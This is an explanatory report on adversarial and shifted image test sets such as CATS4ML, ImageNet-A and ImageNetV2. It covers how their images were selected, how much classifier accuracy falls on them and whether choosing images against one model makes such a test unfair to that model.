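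In Task 2, 14 new raters reached a clear verdict on 1,886 of the 3,673 pairs that Task 1 had left ambiguous, but Task 2 also asked a different question, which may explain many of those verdicts. When a photo lacks the necessary information, extra votes only confirm that people can't tell. More votes can still serve both aims by sorting pairs more accurately into clear and ambiguous ones.

Keeping the clear and ambiguous pairs as separate tests seems the best compromise. A developer could count errors on the clear pairs and use the ambiguous ones to check whether a model is less confident where people disagree. A single accuracy figure for both would mix wrong answers with answers that many raters would accept.

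## How far does measured accuracy fall, and on which images?

Parrish and colleagues measured how often classifiers fail on the CATS4ML images, using the 6,564 image-label pairs on which raters had reached a clear yes or no. They ran six classifiers on each pair and counted how many disagreed with the raters. They call this count, from 0 to 6, the pair's adversariality. The six classifiers are unpublished Google variants of Inception V2, dating from 2015 to 2022.

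| Models that disagreed with the raters | Pairs | Share | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,784 | 27.2% | 485 |
| 1 | 1,207 | 18.4% | 1,582 |
| 2 | 1,426 | 21.7% | 2,151 |
| 3 | 578 | 8.8% | 1,560 |
| 4 | 472 | 7.2% | 636 |
| 5 | 387 | 5.9% | 138 |
| 6 | 710 | 10.8% | 13 |

Both versions of the study contain an error. The published version misprints the share for four models as 2.7%. The 2023 preprint correctly gives 7.2%, but it reports 18.4% as the share of pairs that fooled at least one model. In fact, 18.4% fooled exactly one model, and 72.8% fooled at least one.

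The six models gave 6 × 6,564 = 39,384 answers, of which 13,876 contradicted the raters. That is an error rate of 35.2%, so the models' average accuracy, measured as agreement with the human label, was about 65%.

The last column gives the number of pairs expected if all pairs were equally hard and the models erred independently, each at the average rate. The expected number of pairs that fool exactly k models is 6,564 × C(6, k) × 0.352^k × 0.648^(6 − k), where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of six. Under these assumptions, about 13 pairs would fool all six models, but 710 did. If the models had different error rates with the same average, the expected number would be even lower. Some photos are probably hard for any classifier, but six variants of one design are also likely to share weaknesses, and the counts don't show how much each cause contributes.

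Of the 10,668 distinct pairs, including the ambiguous ones, 44.8% were clear to people but misclassified by at least one model, and 6.7% were misclassified by all six. Contributors therefore submitted about 15 distinct pairs for each one that every model got wrong.

### Is 65% a low score?

The size of the drop in accuracy is unknown because the study has no ordinary test set to compare with. A fair comparison would need other Open Images photos, drawn at random under the same 23 labels, with the same mix of fitting and non-fitting labels and the same raters. The drop on the CATS4ML photos would be 30 points if the six models agreed with people on 95% of those image-label pairs, but only 10 points if they agreed on 75%.

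The score is also hard to interpret by itself because the correct answer is "yes" for most of the set. Raters judged that the label fitted in 4,300 of the 6,564 clear pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65.5% of the time, slightly more often than the average model.

A program could do much better still without looking at the photos. Contributors searched mostly for birds and smiles that a classifier would miss, and for images it would wrongly label as muffins or chopsticks, so the proposed label alone usually predicts the raters' verdict. A rule that always gives the majority verdict for each label, such as "yes" for birds and "no" for muffins, would agree with the raters on 5,932 pairs, or 90.4%. None of the six models in the study can have matched that, because they all failed on the same 710 pairs, which limits each of them to 89.2%.

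The rule uses the answers and would be useless on other photos, but it shows that overall agreement is a bad summary of this set. A developer who tests a new model on it would do better to calculate accuracy separately for fitting and non-fitting labels and average the two, so that a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 50%.

Parrish and colleagues report no accuracies for individual models, so it isn't clear whether the newer variants did better than the older ones. Some of the six models had been used to help label Open Images. Contributors chose photos partly by looking at labels from such models, so the ones used for labelling may well have done worse than the rest.

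The table also counts narrow and confident mistakes equally, although Aroyo and Paritosh wanted photos on which models are confidently wrong. Some of the 4,780 pairs that fooled a model may be borderline cases that uncertainty sampling would have found anyway.

The results are also old. The newest of the six dates from 2022 at the latest and uses a design from 2015, so the results don't show how today's classifiers, or models that take both images and text, would do on the same photos.

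### What people thought had gone wrong

In the second round of rating, people who thought the machine's answer was wrong could choose "other" or one of these seven reasons:

- The photo shows something that looks like the labelled thing, such as a bat for "bird".
- The labelled thing looks unusual.
- The background misled the model.
- The labelled thing is out of its usual context, for instance against no background at all.
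- The picture is an artistic depiction.
- The label can mean different things.
- The image quality is poor.

Parrish and colleagues counted a reason for a pair if at least 25% of its raters chose it, which with 14 raters means four people. Raters could give a second reason, so one pair can count under several headings. These are the four most common choices for the 4,671 clear pairs that had fooled at least one model and gone through the second round:

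| Models fooled | Pairs | Looks similar | Unusual depiction | Misleading background | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,137 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1,404 | 15% | 59% | 41% | 39% |
| 3 | 562 | 18% | 55% | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 471 | 31% | 48% | 37% | 23% |
| 5 | 387 | 51% | 39% | 29% | 22% |
| 6 | 710 | 55% | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| All | 4,671 | 23% | 38% | 28% | 22% |

In the study's table, raters attributed errors to an unusual depiction for 1,768 pairs, a misleading background for 1,294 and visual similarity for 1,083. Yet visual similarity is described in the study's text as the most frequent reason. Among pairs on which two or more models failed, it was the most common reason only when five or six failed. Its share rises steadily as more models fail, while the share of unusual depictions falls as the number of failing models rises from two.

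In the first row, which covers pairs that fooled a single model, hardly any reason reached the threshold, presumably because the machine's answer shown to raters was usually right and there was no error to explain. Without this row, unusual depiction rises to 50% of the remaining pairs, misleading background to 36% and visual similarity to 29%, but the order stays the same.

The rise in visual similarity may partly reflect which labels contributors chose. Look-alikes mainly cause false alarms, while unusual depictions mainly cause misses. False alarms can occur only on pairs whose label doesn't fit, and four labels (chopsticks, canoe, muffin and chef) make up 81% of those pairs. If all six models tended to mistake thin sticks for chopsticks and small cakes for muffins, that alone could make visual similarity the top reason in the hardest group. Error counts for each label would show whether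 this happened, but the published tables don't include them.

Artistic depictions account for only 59 pairs in the table and ambiguous labels for 117, but both are probably underrepresented relative to the whole collection, because the table includes only pairs on which raters reached a clear verdict. Raters often disagreed about whether a painted bird counts as a bird, so many such pictures were left out.

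These reasons are people's guesses about a model whose workings they couldn't see. One photo may contain both an odd-looking bird and a busy background, and a rater can't tell which caused the error. Removing the background and running the model again would test the guess, as Borji did when he cropped the ObjectNet photos. "Other" was the fourth most common choice, at 22%, so the list left out a good part of what raters thought they saw. It seems safe to use the reasons to decide which photos to examine first, but not to treat them as established causes of the errors.

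### How researchers collected ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is the best-known comparison for CATS4ML, but researchers collected its images themselves and selected them based on a classifier's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two of them would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided overlapping classes, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", common backdrops, such as "valley", and abstract classes, such as "spiral". CATS4ML's organizers did nearly the opposite by including "coach" and "teacher".

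The photos came from sites including iNaturalist, where users post and name animals and plants, and Flickr, where they tag photos. The group preferred users' labels to an image search because search engines rank pictures with neural networks, so photos that such networks can't recognize would tend not to appear in the results. CATS4ML's contributors faced this problem whenever they looked for missed objects in a viewer that relied largely on machine-made labels.

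The group then filtered the photos with two versions of ResNet-50. It had trained one further on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet model restricted to predicting those classes. The group ran both networks on ten crops of every photo and removed the photo if either network classified any crop correctly. It also removed photos for which either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

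This second rule ensures that the networks gave the right class a low probability, but it doesn't require high confidence in a wrong one. A photo still qualifies if a network gives the right class 10% and spreads the rest over many others. ImageNet-A therefore contains known unknowns (errors made with low confidence) as well as unknown unknowns (errors made with high confidence). Some of its errors are extremely confident. In one photo, the classifier labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although no pumpkin or carved face was visible.

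Some confusions, such as Persian cat for lynx, would have dominated the set, so the shortlist included each one at most 15 times. This cap makes the errors more varied but hides how often each occurs. To select the final 7,500 photos, people reviewed the shortlist by hand and kept clear, good-quality photos that showed only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of the errors but don't count them by type, though many would fit the CATS4ML categories. One network labeled a dragonfly a banana, probably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Others associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, wood with nails and snow with shovels. Networks also often labeled shadows on the ground as sundials. Fog, poor focus and leaves in front of the subject caused errors too, whereas in CATS4ML poor image quality was the reason for only 1% of pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues left out paintings,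 toys and sculptures, so ImageNet-A avoids the question of whether a picture of a bird should be labeled a bird.

### What the first tests on ImageNet-A found

On ImageNet-A, unlike CATS4ML, it is possible to measure a fall. One of the networks in the 2019 experiments, a ResNeXt-50 trained only on the 200 classes, got 89.2% of ordinary ImageNet photos of those classes right and 1.3% of the ImageNet-A photos, a drop of 88 points. A later version of the study gives results for many more networks:

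| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, the design used as the filter | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 9.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, large version | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-tiny | 7.3% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

ResNet-50 scores near zero because the group had removed the photos it could recognize. Several other networks did just as badly, although they weren't used in the filtering. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is far less accurate than DenseNet-121 on ordinary photos, scored almost the same as it here, so a score around 2% evidently doesn't distinguish a good network from a poor one.

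Hendrycks and colleagues tried three ways to raise the scores: changing the training images, adding more of them and changing the network.

Changing the training images hardly helped. The group trained a network on ImageNet together with Stylized ImageNet, a copy whose photos carry the textures of artworks, so that a model can't rely on texture to recognize an object. Accuracy rose from 1.3% to 2.1%. Adversarial training raised accuracy slightly in the 2019 experiments and lowered it slightly in the later ones. The 2019 gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary photos, which fell from 89.2% to 81.9% with the strongest kind of adversarial training.

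Extra training data helped only in very large amounts. Training a ResNet-50 first on Places365, a large collection of scenes, did not improve its accuracy. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not improve its accuracy on the remaining 20% either. Training it first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photos, raised accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, but the network still misclassified almost nine in ten photos.

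The network's design seemed to matter more. Larger networks did better, with ResNet-152 outperforming ResNet-50, for example. So did networks with Squeeze-and-Excitation, an addition that strengthens or weakens each internal feature according to a summary of the whole image. Adding it to one ResNeXt-101 raised accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet-A but by less than one on ordinary photos, and the group concluded that ordinary test sets can hide the benefit of an improvement. But that example was favourable, since in the later table the same addition gained only three to four points on each of three ResNets.

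DeiT-base has the best score in the table. It is a transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another. It was also trained differently from the older networks, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from its design. Larger DeiT models again did better, and the two smaller ones scored below Res2Net-152.

The group also checked whether networks knew when they were likely to be wrong. Its measure was the root-mean-square calibration error:

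√E[(P(correct | confidence = c) − c)²]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, P is how often it is right at that confidence, and E is the average over its answers. A model that was 90% confident about every photo but classified only 2% of them correctly would have a calibration error of 88 percentage points. Increasing model size and adding Squeeze-and-Excitation each reduced the calibration error on ImageNet-A. CATS4ML has no comparable result, although its purpose was to find confident errors.

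These findings all concern networks from before 2022, most of them trained only on ImageNet. Later models score far higher, and the finding that architecture matters more than data may not hold for them. Researchers still use the photos. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses them to audit models that connect images with text.

### Can the two sets be compared?

Accuracy averages 65% on CATS4ML but is 2% for many networks on ImageNet-A. Much of this gap comes from the difference in tasks rather than from harder images. Random guessing would get 50% on CATS4ML, where a model answers yes or no for each image-label pair, but only 0.5% on ImageNet-A, where it has to pick one of 200 classes.

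The rest comes largely from which pairs the organizers kept. CATS4ML includes the 1,784 clear pairs that fooled no model, which ImageNet-A's filter would have removed. Without them, the same models' average agreement with the raters falls from 65% to 52%. It falls to 14% if only the pairs that fooled at least four models are kept, and to zero if only those that fooled all six are kept.

One way to imitate ImageNet-A's method more closely is to use one CATS4ML model as the filter and keep only the pairs it got wrong. The filter then scores zero. When the results for all six possible filters are pooled, the other five models agree with the raters on about 41% of the remaining pairs. That is worse than tossing a coin, whereas DenseNet-121's 2.2% on ImageNet-A is better than guessing.

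## Does the fall show a weak classifier or a test chosen against it?

A classifier's score on an adversarial test set depends partly on whose errors went into the set. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and 50 of those images are the same. Their errors can make several test sets:

| Test set | Images | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
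| A's errors | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| B's errors | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Errors of either | 150 | 33% | 33% |
| Errors of both | 50 | 0% | 0% |

Classifier A looks much worse than B on the second set and much better on the third, although the two are equally accurate. Even a less accurate classifier can outscore B on A's errors. If C gets 150 of the 1,000 images wrong but only 20 of them are among A's errors, it scores 80% on A's errors, 30 points more than B, because most of its errors are on images that A gets right.

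A classifier's score on a test chosen against it doesn't estimate how often it fails in use. A classifier scores 0% on a test made of its own errors whether it fails on one image in ten or one in ten thousand, because rarer errors only take longer to find. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that anyone could build a test consisting entirely of an imperfect model's errors.

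The share of contributors' attempts that succeed has the same limitation. *Dynabench* reports confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% for its first four text tasks and concludes that language processing is far from solved. These rates come from examples that people wrote to fool the models, so they are weak evidence of how often the models fail on everyday text.

### A fall without an adversary

Accuracy can also fall on a new test set when nobody has selected images against a model. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They took photos from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. No classifier's answers influenced the choice. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage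 points, as in these examples:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Fall in points | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 and 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 and 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 and 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 and 64 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

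new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the fall. Chance is too small to explain it, because the margin of error with 10,000 photos is about one percentage point. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, which is evidence against developers having tuned their models to the old test images over the years, since the later models should then have lost the most. The remaining cause is a difference between the old and new photos. The group recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of its candidate photos.

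*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 photos about equally well. This suggested that the classifiers had a real weakness, since a slight change in the photos lowered their accuracy by 11 points or more but hardly affected people's.

### How noisy votes made the new photos harder

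Much of that fall had a statistical cause. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult by matching their selection frequencies. A photo's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it when asked which photos in a grid show a given object. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photos had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they would choose four of the ten new goldfish photos from that range.

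Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of the frequency. Suppose eight of ten workers pick an ImageNet photo and eight of ten pick a new candidate. The ImageNet photo comes from an already quality-checked collection, so its true frequency is probably higher than 0.8. The candidate comes from an unchecked pool with many poor photos, so its eight votes are more likely to be a lucky result. The new photo is therefore probably harder, even though both received the same number of votes.

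Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. After ten flips of every coin, about one fair coin in 1,000 has landed heads each time, and you can distinguish it from a rigged one only by flipping it again.

They also give a simple model of the bias. Suppose the true frequencies in the unchecked pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. After matching on n votes per photo, the new set is a mixture of the two:

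[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × unchecked pool

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, only 71% of the new set resembles ImageNet, and 29% resembles the unchecked pool. Forty votes would reduce the unchecked pool's share to 9%, but no finite number of votes would eliminate it.

The group then showed each photo to 40 new workers. ImageNetV2's average frequency was slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original votes, 73% against 71%, but lower in the new votes, 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7 ± 1.0 point fall remain unexplained.

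*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* offers another explanation. It compares 315 networks and finds that the gap between the two sets narrows noticeably when any valid label counts as correct. A photo with several objects may also get fewer votes for any one of them, so the two explanations probably overlap and their effects can't simply be added.

The same bias could affect a comparison set for CATS4ML. Suppose researchers matched ordinary photos to the submitted ones by the share of raters who said yes. If 14 of 19 raters said yes to each, the ordinary photo would probably be clearer, because most ordinary photos are clear and many submitted ones are not. Classifiers would then do better on the ordinary set partly because it was easier, and the submitted photos would look more damaging than they are. Researchers could detect the difference by collecting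 new votes after the matching.

### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Better models usually do better on every test set, so a high score on a hard one may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models tested on an ordinary set and a shifted one, which contains a different kind of photo. The first model falls from 80% to 75%, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted set even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

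To separate the two, they define effective robustness, which is the accuracy a model has on the shifted set beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β (unrelated to the beta distribution above) gives the accuracy expected on the shifted set for a given acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimated it by converting accuracies to logits and fitting a line to the results of 78 ordinary ImageNet models. With the simpler line of Recht and colleagues, a model that gets 80% on ImageNet should get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it actually gets 71% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

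They tested 204 models this way. On ImageNetV2 and three similar sets, methods meant to make a model robust mostly left it on the line. More training data helped some models, but not all. On ImageNetV2, the gains among the more accurate networks were around one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

A positive effective robustness (ρ) doesn't by itself make a model more useful. On a test that counts the worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower than the same network without that training. Their ordinary accuracy had dropped so far that these scores were still higher than expected for models with that accuracy.

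### How a filtered set departs from the trend

ImageNet-A consists of photos that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photos brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that nobody filtered against a model, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later models close the gap slowly.

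The bend is roughly what a filter would produce if some images were harder than others for every classifier. Suppose each classifier fails on all images above a certain difficulty, and the filter fails on a share e₀ of the pool. A weaker classifier fails on every image the filter keeps and scores zero. A stronger one, with error rate e, gets (e₀ − e) / e₀ of those images right. If e₀ is 10%, about the usual error rate on ordinary photos of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, each point of ordinary accuracy adds ten points on the filtered set. The real photos came from other websites and passed a stricter filter, so it is partly luck that this figure is close to eight, but a steep rise can occur without any special gain in robustness.

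This makes effective robustness hard to interpret on a filtered set. A line fitted to the weak models would be almost flat, so any model slightly better than the filtering model would seem very robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines for models weaker and stronger than ResNet-50. They conclude that filtering against a model doesn't necessarily produce a harder kind of test, because the set may be hard only for the models that existed when it was built.

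A similar case occurred in language processing. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the new language model BERT scored 86%.

### Is such a test fair to the target model?

The most detailed evidence on fairness also comes from language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing test sets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the target model. Their filtering algorithm, AFLite, uses the target model to convert each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removes the test items that most of them get right, repeating this until few items qualify for removal.

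Filtering with stronger target models generally produced harder sets. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full version of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the version filtered with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

But the ranking also changed with the choice of target model, especially when that model was strong. Part of this is sampling noise. If 500 items remain and a model gets 40% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about four points either way, so the set can't reliably rank 18 models that all score between 35% and 45%.

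Filtering hurt the target model more than the others, and noise doesn't explain the difference. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, a model typically dropped several places in the ranking when its own base model had served as the filter, and no model rose. Phang and colleagues trained the ranked copies separately from those used as filters, so training a model again doesn't remove the disadvantage.

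Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed, some of which may simply have wrong labels.

The results for crowdsourced sets, which are closer to CATS4ML, are milder. Phang and colleagues tested models on two sets of examples that people had written to fool a target model. On two rounds of one set, the target model, RoBERTa-Large, scored clearly below chance. But the examples were hard for nearly all models, and stronger models still tended to do better. Because so few sets were available, Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about how much human contributors distort a ranking of models.

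Bowman and Dahl object to the incentive as well as the ranking. In their view, collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Developers can raise their score by making fewer errors or by making different ones, as C did against B. They might even avoid the target model's training data on purpose so that their model makes different errors. Filtering also removes examples the target model already handles well, so the test won't penalize a new model that does worse on them. Their position paper argues from the logic of selection and reports no new experiments.

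Bowman and Dahl prefer larger and more carefully labelled ordinary tests, but these are expensive. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as much test data. They also want ordinary tests to become harder, but not by selecting whatever one model gets wrong.

A more recent study shows that people can produce such a bias deliberately. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, without changing their meaning. They looked for wording that would lower one language model's score with little effect on the others, and the reworded sets could materially change the ranking. Someone who wanted B to look better than A could do the same with photographs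 just by publishing the ones A misclassified.

There is some evidence of unfairness in image tests too. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP got wrong, and Guo measured the effective robustness of 22 models of the same general type on it. They scored 3.7 points below the trend, as expected if filtering with one model lowers the scores of similar models most. With corrected labels, they scored 2.1 points above the trend. But on the half of the set that comes from ImageNet, where people had supplied the corrections, they were still 8.4 points below it, compared with 12.5 before correction. For the other half, Guo used two AI judges that chose among classes partly suggested by a model of CLIP's type, which may have favoured similar models. The better-checked half is therefore still consistent with an unfair filter, although those photos may also be difficult for these models for other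 reasons.

### Failures that other models share

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the photos in ImageNet-A are also hard for other models, such as DenseNet-121, which did no better than the ResNet-50 design used as the filter. They take this as a sign that the models share weaknesses. In the two-classifier example, shared weaknesses would mean that B fails on nearly all of A's errors instead of half. Hendrycks and colleagues add that errors carry over less reliably in language tasks, citing a case in which a weaker model was often right where BERT was wrong. The results of Phang and colleagues may therefore overstate the problem for images.

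The strength of this reply depends on what counts as transfer. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a strict definition, under which a model that took no part in the filtering must not do significantly better than the one that did. DenseNet-121 meets that condition, but Res2Net-152 does not, since its accuracy is 22.4% and ResNet-50's is 2.2%. Networks may also share errors because their training data has features in common, such as the same 1,000 classes and the same habits of Flickr photographers. Shared errors are therefore good evidence that the fall is not due to a quirk of one network, but weaker evidence about classifiers trained differently.

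Images with wrong labels will also seem to fool models that weren't used to select them, since every good classifier will disagree with the labels. Guo's test, which allows for this, starts from 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models, from two families that had no part in the selection, got 22% of these right, but about half of their apparent errors were on images with wrong labels. On the 444 images that showed only the labelled class according to two separate relabellings, the same 36 models got 44% right. The selected images were therefore hard for other kinds of model too, but much less so than the 22% suggests.

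### Choosing images against several models

If the bias comes from relying on one target model, using several should reduce it. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of models, and *Dynabench* recommends current models of many different designs, each trained from several random starting points. In the table at the start of this section, combining both classifiers' errors gives A and B the same score, 33%.

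A classifier that wasn't used to choose the images still has an advantage. Suppose D also gets 100 of the 1,000 images wrong, and 60 of these are among the 150 that A or B got wrong. D scores 60% on those 150, almost twice as much as A and B, although its ordinary accuracy is the same. The advantage is largest when every target model has to fail on an image. The six CATS4ML models score zero on the 710 pairs that all of them got wrong, so any new classifier will do at least as well there. *Dynabench* acknowledges that nobody can account for future models, and expresses the hope that a group of good current ones is a reasonable approximation.

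Test builders still use this method. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting work, began with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart. Its developers then kept the ten groups of tasks that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This disadvantages those three models less than keeping only the tasks they failed, because a hard group can include tasks they solved. But a fourth model of equal ability would probably still score slightly higher than they do.

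Adding models also doesn't reduce the number of ambiguous items. Phang and colleagues found that every target model they tried tended to leave more of them in the test set, so a combination of models would too.

### Looking for faults instead of ranking

The bias matters much less to a developer who only wants to repair A, because A's errors are the right images to study and its score of 0% doesn't need to be interpreted. If A mislabelled kayaks as canoes in 40 of the 100 errors, that is useful to know whether or not B makes the same mistake.

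The adversarial score becomes misleading again after A is repaired. Suppose the new version gets 70 of A's 100 old errors right but fails on 70 images that the old version classified correctly. Its ordinary accuracy is still 90%, but the adversarial set shows only the improvement. *Dynabench* therefore recommends testing on both ordinary and adversarial data, to cover average and worst cases. It also advises testing each model on all earlier rounds, because contributors who concentrate on one weakness may not notice that an old one has returned.

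Repeated rounds of this kind may not lead to better models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves mathematically that they can help, but the benefit is "more subtle than hoped" and comes with a lot of added complexity, even on the optimistic assumption that model builders and data labelers are both competent.

Bowman and Dahl suggest comparing classifiers instead by how hard it is for contributors to find valid errors in each. One group could search for classifier A's errors and another for B's, using the same pool, the same amount of time and the same raters. Neither classifier would then face a set chosen only against the other. If contributors needed 20 attempts per confirmed error for A and 40 for B, that would count in B's favour. The result would still depend on the contributors' skill and where they looked, so the groups would have to be large or swap classifiers halfway through.

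## Do the conclusions about robustness hold for newer models?

ImageNet-A is the easiest adversarial test set to follow over time, because researchers have kept testing new models on its 7,500 photos. In its builders' experiments, no network classified more than 28.2% of them correctly, but by 2023 one had reached 87.7%.

### ImageNet-A after its publication

The scores below come from *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), *EVA-02* (2023) and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, the 2026 audit of models that connect images with text.

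| Model | Training data | Protocol | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet classifier, 224-pixel crop | 0.2% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | ImageNet | ImageNet classifier, 600-pixel input | 44.7% | Li and colleagues |
| The same network inside an object detector | ImageNet, some objects boxed | Most confident detection is the answer | 54.0% | Li and colleagues |
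| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet and a huge outside collection | ImageNet classifier | 83.7% | Li and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million images with texts | Zero-shot, 224-pixel crop | 71.3% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| EVA-02-B | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | Fine-tuned classifier | 78.1% | *EVA-02* |
| EVA-02-L | 38 million images, then ImageNet | Fine-tuned classifier | 87.7% | *EVA-02* |
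| Six adversarially trained CLIP models | CLIP's data, then perturbed images | Zero-shot, one prompt | 34.2% as a group | *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* |

A zero-shot model gets no extra training on ImageNet's labelled photos. It compares the picture with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a lynx", and chooses the closest match. A fine-tuned classifier is first trained on about 1.2 million of those labelled photos, so CLIP's zero-shot score of 71.3% and EVA-02-L's fine-tuned score of 87.7% don't measure the same ability.

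Even two zero-shot scores may not be comparable. The 2026 audit used one sentence per class, whereas *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists dozens of templates, including some for blurry, dark and hard-to-see objects. Scores also depend on the number of candidate classes. Taesiri and colleagues let models choose among ImageNet-A's 200 classes, which is easier than choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

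It is unclear what data EfficientNet-L2 was trained on. Li and colleagues attribute its score to training on 3.5 billion Instagram photos, but Taesiri and colleagues used a published copy of the network with "jft" in its name, which refers to a private Google collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a network's design mattered more than its data, partly because pretraining on ImageNet-21K's 14 million photos raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A to only 11.4%. Newer results don't support that ranking. ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and CLIP ViT-L/14 all get 75% to 76% on ordinary ImageNet photos, but on ImageNet-A they get 0.2%, 9.6% and 71.3%. CLIP is larger than the other two, but its training data are the more obvious difference. But EVA-02-B reached 78.1% with the same ImageNet-21K photos as the ResNet-50 that scored 11.4%, so design and training method still matter a great deal.

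The best models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A. Its builders estimated human accuracy at about 90%, and the annotator who checked a sample for Guo thought that 10% of the labels were wrong. Bad labels may cause many of the remaining errors of a model that scores 87.7%, so small differences between the best models mean little.

Some summaries make the progress look even greater. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) reports a gap of only 0.2 points between the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy across ImageNet and its variants. But that average includes ImageNet, a relabelled copy that accepts several answers per photo, and several sets with far fewer classes. High scores on these can cancel out low scores on the others, so the small gap doesn't show that the model classifies hard photos as well as ordinary ones.

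The early finding that adversarial training barely helps on ImageNet-A has held up better. In the 2026 audit, CLIP models with such training did worse than standard CLIP, while SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model without it, did best in nearly every test. AdvProp, which adds perturbed images to the ordinary training photos, is a partial exception. It raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 38.1% to 44.7%.

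### Was the background to blame?

Li and colleagues suspected that many ImageNet-A photos were hard because the object was small, surrounded by clutter or in an unusual place, such as a stingray on a beach. They mapped which areas had led a ResNeXt-50 to its answer in 100 randomly chosen photos. In about 70% of the photos the model got wrong, those areas didn't overlap with the object.

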